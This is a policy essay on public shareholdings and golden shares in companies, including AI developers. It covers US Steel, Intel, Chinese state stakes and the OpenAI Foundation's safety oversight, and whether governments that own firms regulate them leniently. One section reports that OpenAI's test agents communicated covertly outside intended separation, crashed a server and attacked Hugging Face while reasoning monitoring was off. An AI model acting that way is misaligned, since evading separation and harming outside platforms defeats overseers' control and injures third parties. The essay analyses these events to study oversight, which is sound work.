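The US government owns almost none of U.S. Steel's value, but it has more power over some of the company's decisions than Norway has over those of any technology company. When Nippon Steel completed its $14.9 billion purchase in June 2025, U.S. Steel issued the government one golden share. President Trump or someone he designates exercises the share's rights while he is in office, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will exercise them afterwards.

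Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel may not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or incorporate abroad
- move production or jobs out of the US
- close or idle its American plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages
- reduce or delay the $11 billion it promised to invest by 2028

The government may also appoint one independent director.

Three months later the company told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. It planned to keep paying the 800 or so employees, so it may have thought it was honouring the agreement. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan, and the company dropped it. Wilkins and Tucker's remark that the administration had forced a plant to reopen refers to this episode, though at first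 the government kept the plant running. U.S. Steel later decided to restart a blast furnace there too, citing customer demand.

The veto worked because each step from holding the share to influencing the company's conduct was easy. The company had announced the plan to its workers, the agreement covered plant closures, the government needed no special expertise to understand what a closure meant, and the company only had to continue what it was already doing.

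A developer's release of a new model would be fairly easy to cover in the same way, but a decision to train an unfinished model with fewer safeguards would be much harder because no outsider would see it. A golden share in an AI developer would therefore need to come with a duty to notify. For example, the charter could require 30 days' notice before any training run above a certain size and let the government's own testers examine the model.

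The $11 billion clause may partly answer the objection that a veto can't make a company do anything new. U.S. Steel promised the investment first, and the government can now stop it from backing out. A developer could similarly promise to use a tenth of its computing power for safety research and need the government's consent to use less. This would work only if the developer agreed to the promise at the start. Nippon Steel agreed because it needed the government's permission to buy the company, and the leading AI developers don't currently need any comparable permission.

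A larger stake can carry less power than the golden share. The government owns 9.9% of Intel but has no seat on its board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. If OpenAI's proposed 5% gift came on the same terms, it would give the public no say over safety.

### China's small stakes

China's government has tried to influence private technology companies from inside without buying control of them. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined 15 companies that the state named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. State shareholders owned an average of 6.17% of each company. They held 41.6% of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and had no stake in ten of the others.

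These figures understate the state's presence, because the study generally counted only shares in the parent company. Alibaba and Tencent are listed as having no state ownership, although a fund controlled by China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in their subsidiaries. The list is also too old to include DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

A state that holds a minority stake often has a seat on the board. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, agreed to buy 15% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek in the early 2010s. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one director nominated by China Mobile. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a state investment company with 5.29% of the shares sits on a similar committee. Ping An said it adopted all the committee members' suggestions, which Cheng and Lim take as a sign of influence. This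 is weak evidence, because the statement doesn't show that the state's director ever wanted something the other members didn't.

China's version of the golden share is called a special management share. It is usually about 1% of a company and can carry a board seat and a veto over matters such as investments and executive appointments. The Communist Party first proposed such shares in 2013 for state-owned media companies that were restructuring.

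The publicly known uses of China's small state stakes still mostly concern media. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official with a background in propaganda. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, said the arrangement was connected with Chinese licences for news and video and had no effect outside China. In 2023 the internet regulator's fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. The state appears to have used its rights as a shareholder to supervise what people read and watch, and there is little sign that it used them to make AI models safer.

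It also had less need to. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit public chatbots that could influence opinion for a security assessment, so the government can keep a model off the market without owning a share in its developer. The same agency supervises this system and controls the fund that buys the shares. The shares add an early view of a company's plans and a chance to object in private. Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope American public directors would get the same.

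Cheng and Lim argue that companies with state directors adjust to political expectations without needing instructions. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of the shares hard to separate from other political pressure. Many Chinese technology founders sit on national political bodies, and executives at companies with no state shareholder also know what happens to those who offend the government. Companies might not defer as much to a director appointed by a weaker or more divided government.

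### OpenAI's nonprofit owner

The OpenAI Foundation is the closest existing thing to a public owner with power over AI safety. It isn't part of any government, but its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and controls the company through special Class N shares.

These powers rest partly on promises OpenAI made to two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, when it restructured in October 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the foundation alone would appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This restriction removes the usual difficulty with directors' duties more completely than the rules for public benefit corporations do.

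The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the usual remedies, such as extra safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every company board meeting and receives whatever information the company's directors regularly get. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential ones.

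The attorneys general got weaker powers for themselves. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The memorandum doesn't let California veto either step, though the state would have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. It also leaves the foundation free to give up its Class N shares.

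OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to create shares that can vote on directors, with exceptions for one existing class of shares. Its managers alone therefore probably couldn't give the US government a say in choosing directors.

### What the committee did in practice

In 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. He said that at other times the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model before the final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. These delays are the best available evidence that an owner can affect a frontier developer's conduct, but OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed, for how long, or what the delays achieved.

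The more serious test came during 2026, and it involved models that nobody had proposed to release. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages on an improvised internal board |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that they don't need to stop it |
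| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair |
| Later in July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI worked out that its own models were behind the attack only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. The foundation's chain of oversight may therefore have failed at the first step. If the company's managers didn't understand what was happening, they couldn't have told the committee, and a right to the board's papers would not have helped. It isn't publicly known whether staff had told the committee about the warning signs in May and June.

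The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but these agents did their damage from inside OpenAI's research systems, before any release decision. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded tighter controls on testing. A golden share that covered only releases would not have let its owner intervene in time.

Staffing is another weakness. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away its money. The memorandum entitles it to ask the company for staff and technology without charge, but it would then be relying on the company's employees to be candid about their own colleagues.

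In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. It also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, and he agreed to withdraw from all the centre's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. OpenAI's owner gained an expert, but the government lost some of his help. The government will have the same problem if it tries to staff both a regulator and a set of public directors from the few people who understand these systems.

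Christiano's arrival met the deadline for a promise, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, also runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner, according to the same page. Because of this overlap, if the foundation's directors used their power to replace the company's board, they would mostly be replacing themselves.

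OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. In September it paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and doesn't mention the committee. The company was also facing bad publicity and an investigation in California, so there is little reason to credit its owner with the change.

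### An owner's powers and a regulator's

The same attorneys general who had relied on the foundation's oversight then used their law enforcement powers. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Its lawsuit names both OpenAI and the foundation, the owner that was supposed to police the company.

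California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

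California's investigation shows that regulators also struggle to get information from companies. Attorney General Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. On paper, Kolter's right to see what the company's board sees is much stronger than the state's subpoena power. But Bonta can ask a judge to punish a refusal, and the state's inquiry produced the figure of 80 incidents.

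Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The suit's more important demands are for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models and for any profits it made from the alleged violations.

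| | Small shareholder | Owner who controls the board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Can request formal records and sue for them | Sees what managers give the board, and can demand more | Can demand documents, and enter the premises if the law allows |
| Punish | Can sue directors on the company's behalf | Can dismiss executives or cut their pay | Can seek fines and court orders |
| Stop a release | Can only advise | Can stop it at that company | Can stop it at every company, if the law allows |

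In the US, a regulator's power to block a model is mostly hypothetical, because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would grant it. California can ask a judge for an order, but that takes time and the judge may refuse. Until Congress acts, the foundation's committee has more direct power to stop an OpenAI model than any American regulator.

Aviation is a better comparison because both kinds of power exist there. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, public pension funds from New York and Colorado sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. Under a 2021 settlement, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in safety or engineering. This was an impressive result for funds with small stakes and no board seats, but it came more than two years after the second crash.

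In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and later capped how many 737s Boeing could build each month. No shareholder could have done either. But before the crashes, the agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the MAX, and had failed to understand the software that caused them. Its power to ground the MAX didn't help until somebody at the agency knew something was wrong with the plane.

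## Whether governments go easy on companies they own

A government that owns part of a company loses money when a regulator blocks the company's product, so the regulator may hesitate to block it. This conflict matters a great deal for AI because a safety rule may require a developer to delay or withhold a model that would have been very profitable.

### When safety and profit pull apart

A government that owns a bank wants the bank to stay solvent, and so does the banking regulator. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, argues that this is why past governments could usually own companies they also regulated, and that AI is different because a safety regulator sometimes has to destroy short-term value. It adds that this can cause trouble even if nobody is corrupt, because a fund manager who did the job properly would tell officials what each delay cost the public.

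A government that owns a coal mine loses money when an inspector closes it, so the conflict between owning a company and regulating it is not unique to AI. But an AI regulator's decision could change the value of a trillion-dollar company, which few mine inspectors' decisions could do.

The conflict extends beyond the release of models. *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* (Investing in AI) asks what a government with OpenAI shares would do about a competition investigation, or about a privacy law that limited the company's use of data. Kalash adds that the government may be the company's customer. A customer's interests differ from a shareholder's, because a government that wants a powerful model for its own agencies loses nothing if the public has to wait for it.

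### The release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Trump administration faced a decision of this kind about OpenAI, though it had announced no stake in the company. On 2 June Trump had signed an order for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them.

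OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Altman told staff officials were approving access one customer at a time.

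OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first US frontier model to clear such a review. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". Both accounts can be true, because the government had no licensing power, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best products and had good reason to do as the White House asked. The government's influence probably delayed the general release by about two weeks.

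Officials reportedly thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's models, yet Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was discussing a public stake with the administration at the time. Those talks could explain the gentler treatment, but Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon could explain it just as well. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake on 2 July, while the restrictions were still in force. The talks had begun before the restrictions, and there is no public evidence that one affected the other. But if the two sides had signed a deal that week, the public would have had no way to tell why the restrictions ended a few days later.

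A short delay like this one is a weak test of the conflict of interest. Even if it had postponed all of OpenAI's future profits by 13 days, which it didn't, the company would have lost about $3 billion in value, and the holder of a 5% stake about $145 million. These estimates use July's valuation of $852 billion and assume that investors discount future profits by 10% a year. On the same assumptions, a six-month delay would have cost that holder about $2 billion, and more if customers had left for a rival.

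### The government's existing share of profits

If the corporate tax already makes the government a partner in every company, as Dean Baker argues, a public stake only enlarges its share. A company that pays the full 21% rate has 79% of its profit left for shareholders, so the government's total share is:

government's share of pre-tax profit = 0.21 + stake × 0.79

| Public stake | Tax on $100 of profit | Public's part of the remaining $79 | Total |
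|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| 5% | $21 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 50% | $21 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

So a 5% stake raises the government's share from 21% to about 25%, while a 50% stake nearly triples it, to about 60%.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion before tax and cause $4 billion of expected harm to other people. A government that compared only its own income with the harm would block the release if it had no stake, because it would gain only $2.1 billion in tax. With a 5% stake, it would gain about $2.5 billion in total and still block the release, but with a 50% stake it would gain about $6 billion and allow it.

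An economist might object that the government with the large stake is making the better decision, since $10 billion of profit is more than $4 billion of harm. A regulator that ignores the owners' losses can be too cautious. But the people harmed may get none of the profit, which is why safety laws often forbid this kind of trade. The $4 billion estimate would also be very uncertain, and officials who stood to gain from the release would have a reason to believe a lower one.

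The formula also assumes that companies pay the full tax rate, but many don't. Ramzanali puts the rate for Amazon and Microsoft at about 2%. At that rate, a 5% stake would more than triple the government's share of profit, to about 7%. The argument that the government already has a stake through taxes is therefore weaker than it looks from the official rate, especially for developers that don't yet pay tax on profits. Investors presumably expect those developers to pay much more tax eventually, though.

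### Why shares may weigh more than taxes

If a regulator's decision cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $6 billion on a 5% stake and about $33 billion in future tax, assuming that the company's value reflects profits taxed at 21%. Officials would probably worry more about the shares, even though the tax loss would be about five times as large.

One reason is that the loss on the shares would appear in a fund's accounts and somebody would have to explain it, while nobody publishes an estimate of the tax OpenAI will pay in 2040. A delay might also send OpenAI's customers to Anthropic. The government would then collect more tax from Anthropic, but a fund that held only OpenAI shares would get nothing back. Sanders's fund would recover some of its loss because it would own half of each company.

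Norway's decision to suspend ethical exclusions that threatened its fund's largest holdings is some evidence that governments go easy on companies they own. However, visible shareholdings make it easier for journalists and voters to notice a conflict of interest. A government that depended on AI companies for tax revenue instead might attract less scrutiny.

### Public power plants and water systems

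The best large comparison of how regulators treat public and private owners is Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), which studies American environmental law. They expected public bodies to break the rules more often, because a private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a town's water manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices. They also expected regulators to be more lenient towards public bodies, for two reasons. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the ultimate threat of closure isn't credible, since the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't, for example, put the Navy out of business.

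Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. In the 1970s, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, fought the application of the Endangered Species Act to its Tellico Dam. It lost in the Supreme Court, and Congress then exempted the dam. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

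Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory using government records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water systems from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water systems. They adjusted the comparison for differences such as facility size or type, past violations and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
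|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or inadequately treated water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failing to test or report on water properly | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
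| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said there was "pretty good evidence" that public facilities violate standards more than private ones. That seems fair, though the differences are small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be breaking air pollution rules in a given year. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public facilities is weaker, since it rests mainly on the gap in fines.

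Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water systems, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules, so the regulator usually wasn't the owner. Only 15 of the power plants belonged to the federal government. The gap in fines may therefore reflect sympathy between public servants more than a government's wish to protect its own money. A government that both owned and regulated a facility might be even more lenient, but this study has too few such cases to tell.

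### The Kingston ash spill

TVA's worst accident allows a rough comparison with a private company. For decades, TVA had piled wet coal ash behind an earth wall about 60 feet high at its Kingston power plant in Tennessee. The wall leaked in 2003 and again in 2006. TVA repaired it and kept using wet storage. TVA's managers had also decided not to include the ash ponds in its dam safety programme.

The EPA could have required safer storage, but in 2000 it decided not to regulate coal ash as hazardous waste. That decision applied to private companies too, so federal ownership of TVA can't easily explain it.

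On 22 December 2008 the wall collapsed. About 5.4 million cubic yards of ash slurry covered some 300 acres and wrecked several homes. TVA's own inspector general concluded that the company might have prevented the spill if it had acted on earlier warnings. The EPA supervised the cleanup, which cost about $1.2 billion, and TVA's electricity customers paid most of that. Tennessee fined TVA $11.5 million in 2010. Federal prosecutors brought no charges, and the Justice Department generally doesn't take other federal bodies to court.

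In February 2014 an ash pond belonging to Duke Energy, a private company, leaked into the Dan River in North Carolina. The leak was roughly a hundredth the size of the Kingston spill. Federal prosecutors charged three Duke subsidiaries, which pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay $102 million for fines and environmental work.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the federal government went easy on its own company, because the charges against Duke covered five plants and years of neglect, and they came after the Kingston spill had shown how dangerous ash ponds were. A private company with political connections can also get some of the leniency that a government-owned one gets. North Carolina had been lenient with Duke before Duke's spill. In 2013 its regulator proposed settling pollution complaints at two plants for about $99,000, when the governor was a former Duke employee of nearly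 three decades.

Federal ownership didn't protect TVA indefinitely, either. In 1999 the EPA accused TVA and several private companies of upgrading old coal plants without installing the required pollution controls. The EPA sued the companies but couldn't sue TVA, so it issued an order, which TVA fought. American Electric Power, one of the private companies, settled in 2007 and promised $4.6 billion of pollution controls. TVA settled four years later, in 2011, and promised a similar amount, $3 billion to $5 billion.

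### Nuclear plants under new owners

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines a change in the ownership of American nuclear reactors. Around 2000, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged regulated prices that largely covered their costs. Many people expected the change to make nuclear power more dangerous, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners to raise profits.

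Hausman compared safety at these reactors before and after the change with safety at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. Fires, unplanned shutdowns, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure if anything fell relative to the other plants, although the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Output rose over the same period. The likely explanation is that the new owners lost a lot of revenue when a reactor shut down, so they had a strong reason to avoid accidents.

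This result is weak evidence for private ownership over state ownership. Most of the old owners were also private companies, so the study tests the effect of price regulation rather than state ownership. The result may also be fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they used only pre-2008 data.

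The explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, as Hausman acknowledges. AI developers don't yet face a regulator with that power. In July one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and by 4 August the GPT-5.6 models were available for US government work, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). A reactor involved in a comparable incident would probably have stayed shut for much longer.

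The quality of inspectors can matter too, whoever owns the plant. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that the US nuclear regulator tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling inspectors' experience would raise scores in staff emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it suggests that a government worried about lenient oversight should consider whom it hires as inspectors as well as its ownership stakes.

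### Chinese companies with former officials

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) looked at political ties instead of ownership. It studied 276 listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. It counted a company as connected if a top executive had been a mayor or vice-mayor of the city where the company was based, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank.

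Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After adjusting for industry, province, size and other differences, Fisman and Wang still found that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high. The pattern also held within companies as connected executives came and went, so permanent differences between companies don't fully explain it.

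Connections seem to have kept inspectors away before fatal accidents but offered little protection afterwards. Among companies that were connected in only some years, the press reported major safety violations in none of the connected years without a worker death, compared with 4.6% of the unconnected ones. This gap could still be chance, since such reports were rare. In years when workers died, the rate was about 16% with or without connections. In the six weeks after a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices also fell by up to 9% more than those of other companies.

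Some provinces then made officials' promotions depend on meeting safety targets. Deaths fell, mainly at the connected companies. But those companies also began to receive fewer pollution fines, which may mean they used their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

Companies don't hire former mayors at random, so something else could explain part of the difference. For example, a company planning risky work might first seek out a politically connected executive. But the deaths, the missing inspections and the effect of the promotion rules are consistent with one another, which makes this the strongest evidence that closeness to government can lead to deaths.

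### Governments that accepted the cost

Some evidence suggests that state ownership can make companies safer. In the early 2000s, China's large state-owned coal mines had far fewer deaths per tonne than its small township mines. The state mines were bigger and had much better equipment, which probably explains most of the difference. But ownership may also matter, because a rich state can afford safety measures that a small operator can't, and politicians may care more about workers' lives than private owners do.

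In 2008 the economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private water systems in the United States complied with regulations about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro dispute this reading and say the earlier results broadly match their own once they account for differences in method.

France provides the clearest example of a regulator acting against its own government's financial interest. In October 2016, just before winter, the French nuclear safety authority gave the power company EDF three months to shut five reactors for checks on their steel. The state owned about 85% of EDF, and the company cut its profit forecast soon afterwards. The regulator was legally independent of the ministers who managed the shares, which probably made it easier to issue the order.

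Governments don't always put the value of their shares first. In 2022 France made EDF, in which it owned shares, sell more of its electricity cheaply to hold down household bills. This was expected to cost the company about €8 billion. If voters came to fear AI strongly enough, a government with shares in OpenAI might also accept a large loss on them to address those fears.

### What a 5% stake might change

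Most of this evidence concerns companies that a government owns outright or that former officials run. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation for the extra violations hardly applies to OpenAI, which can pay for safety measures without asking a town council to raise prices. Their explanation for lenient fines applies in proportion to the government's stake, since a public fund that owned 5% of a company would bear only 5% of any fine.

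Fisman and Wang's data allow a rough test of partial ownership, because the Chinese state owned an average of 18% of each company they studied. The size of the state's stake had no clear link to the death rate. In some of their calculations, companies with larger state stakes were more likely to have at least one death in a year, but that may be partly because they had more workers. Fisman and Wang included state ownership only to adjust their main results, so this is weak evidence that small stakes are harmless.

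A 2006 study of European telephone companies is closer to the question, though it concerns prices and not safety. The economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman examined the fees that regulators let former monopolies charge new competitors for using their networks. Many governments had sold only part of their shares in these companies. Fees tended to be higher where the government still owned a larger share, which helped the former monopoly at its rivals' expense. The effect was weaker where regulators were more independent.

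The US government's investment in General Motors shows how hard it can be to blame a particular failure on government ownership. In 2010, when the Treasury owned most of the company, the federal car safety agency decided not to investigate why airbags in some GM cars had failed to open. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, which a compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, so the 2010 decision may not have been an attempt to protect the government's investment.

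The evidence gives much more reason to worry about Sanders's 50% than about OpenAI's 5%. Together with taxes, half the shares would give the government most of the profit from every release it allowed, while 5% would add only about four percentage points to its share of profit from a company paying the full tax rate. The bigger danger with a small stake is probably political. A president who had promised Americans a share in OpenAI's success would be embarrassed if regulators then declared its newest model unsafe, even if the shares paid each person only $9 a year. Making the shares non-voting wouldn't change that. Judging by the Chinese companies, any leniency would be most likely before an accident, when officials decide how hard to look for problems.

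## Whether stakes would serve political ends, and which rules limit that

A president who controls public shareholdings can use them to win votes, help friends or punish critics. The US government has announced stakes in more than 40 companies since January 2025, so there is already evidence of how it behaves as a shareholder.

### The stakes Washington already has

*Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, Council on Foreign Relations) is the fullest public list, with 48 deals worth $30.3 billion. The count in July was 30 deals worth $26.7 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*), so the 18 newer deals average only about $200 million each. The Commerce Department announced 29 of the 48 deals, and the Defense Department announced 13.

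The government publishes no list of its stakes. Roytburg found the shares scattered across four agencies, which report them in different ways. Companies not listed on a stock market don't have to file anything with the securities regulator, and some announced "stakes" are closer to draft terms than to signed contracts. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent, so no budget document shows how much a stake has gained or lost. The total also depends on the counting method. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals and leaves out the Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment bank, because Congress expressly allowed it to own shares.

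The rescue fund that Congress created in 2008 had much closer supervision, with a special inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits. Its inspector general still complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't hearing what companies did with the money.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

Intel is by far the largest holding. The chipmaker had won large grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and in August 2025 it agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for money it mostly expected to receive anyway. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's official notice to investors, sets out the terms:

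- The government pays $8.87 billion and gets 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each.
- About 159 million of those shares sit with a third party until Intel receives $3.17 billion for a secure chip programme.
- The government can buy another 241 million shares at $20 if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% before August 2030.
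- The government votes with Intel's board, except on matters such as the company's relationship with the government itself.

Some of these terms give the government influence without a vote. Intel's foundry business, for example, lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, so a chief executive might well want to sell it. But at October's share price, selling control of the business would let the government buy about $23 billion of Intel shares for $5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

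The terms for the secure chip payments are even odder. If the programme's funding period ends before Intel has received all the money, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the undelivered shares for free. At any share price below $40, it would gain more by withholding the whole $3.17 billion and taking half the shares than by paying and taking them all. Intel's share price was around $25 in August 2025, but it has since risen far above $40, which removes that incentive.

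Intel's board agreed to the government's stake under pressure. On 7 August President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to China, and four days later Tan went to the White House. A Commerce Department lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes quoted in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Board minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive. The directors approved the deal on Friday 22 August, the day Trump had expected to announce it.

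The stake has done very well as an investment so far. It was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in late October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). The remaining paper gain of roughly $32 billion comes to about $94 per American. The contract has allowed the government to sell since late August 2026, but Mallaby doubts that it ever will, in which case nobody will receive that money.

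Workers did less well. According to Fortune (2025), Tan already expected before the deal to shrink Intel to about 75,000 employees by the end of 2025, a quarter fewer than a year earlier. Patterson and Mallaby put the cuts since the government took its stake at about 15%. Most of these cuts would probably have happened anyway, but the government didn't use its position to prevent them. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that the deal had no meaningful conditions to protect workers or taxpayers. The deal also removed some of the original grant's conditions, including a right to share in profits. The US Steel golden share, by contrast, covers plant closures and jobs.

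### Finding Intel some customers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported calls to Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook were part of a longer campaign to support Intel. In the summer of 2025, Cook was lobbying against a 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and Lutnick told him they wanted Apple to make some of its chips at Intel, according to 龙, in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出*, another summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Apple got its exemption, officially in return for promises to invest in the US. Mion (2026) reports in *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production* that Trump announced in June 2026 that Apple would work with Intel. Nvidia and SpaceX also made deals with Intel after the government bought its stake.

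Lutnick was asking technology executives how they could help Intel even before the government took its stake in August 2025 (CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*), so the shares don't explain all of this. The administration wanted more chips made in America, and it could use tariffs to press Apple. Ownership probably strengthened the motive, since a rising share price let Trump boast of a profit. It also brought the government and Intel closer. Tan now visits Washington about once a month, and Intel's finance chief briefs a Commerce official every quarter, although the contract gives the government no special right to information.

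An AI developer could receive the same help. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, officials could suggest to a bank seeking approval for a merger that it use OpenAI's models instead of Anthropic's. Making the shares non-voting wouldn't prevent this, and the bank would have little reason to tell anyone about it.

The president's own investments add to the suspicion. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets. But the main federal law against officials working on matters that affect their own finances exempts the president, so it would not stop a future president from helping a developer while owning its shares.

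### Who allowed it?

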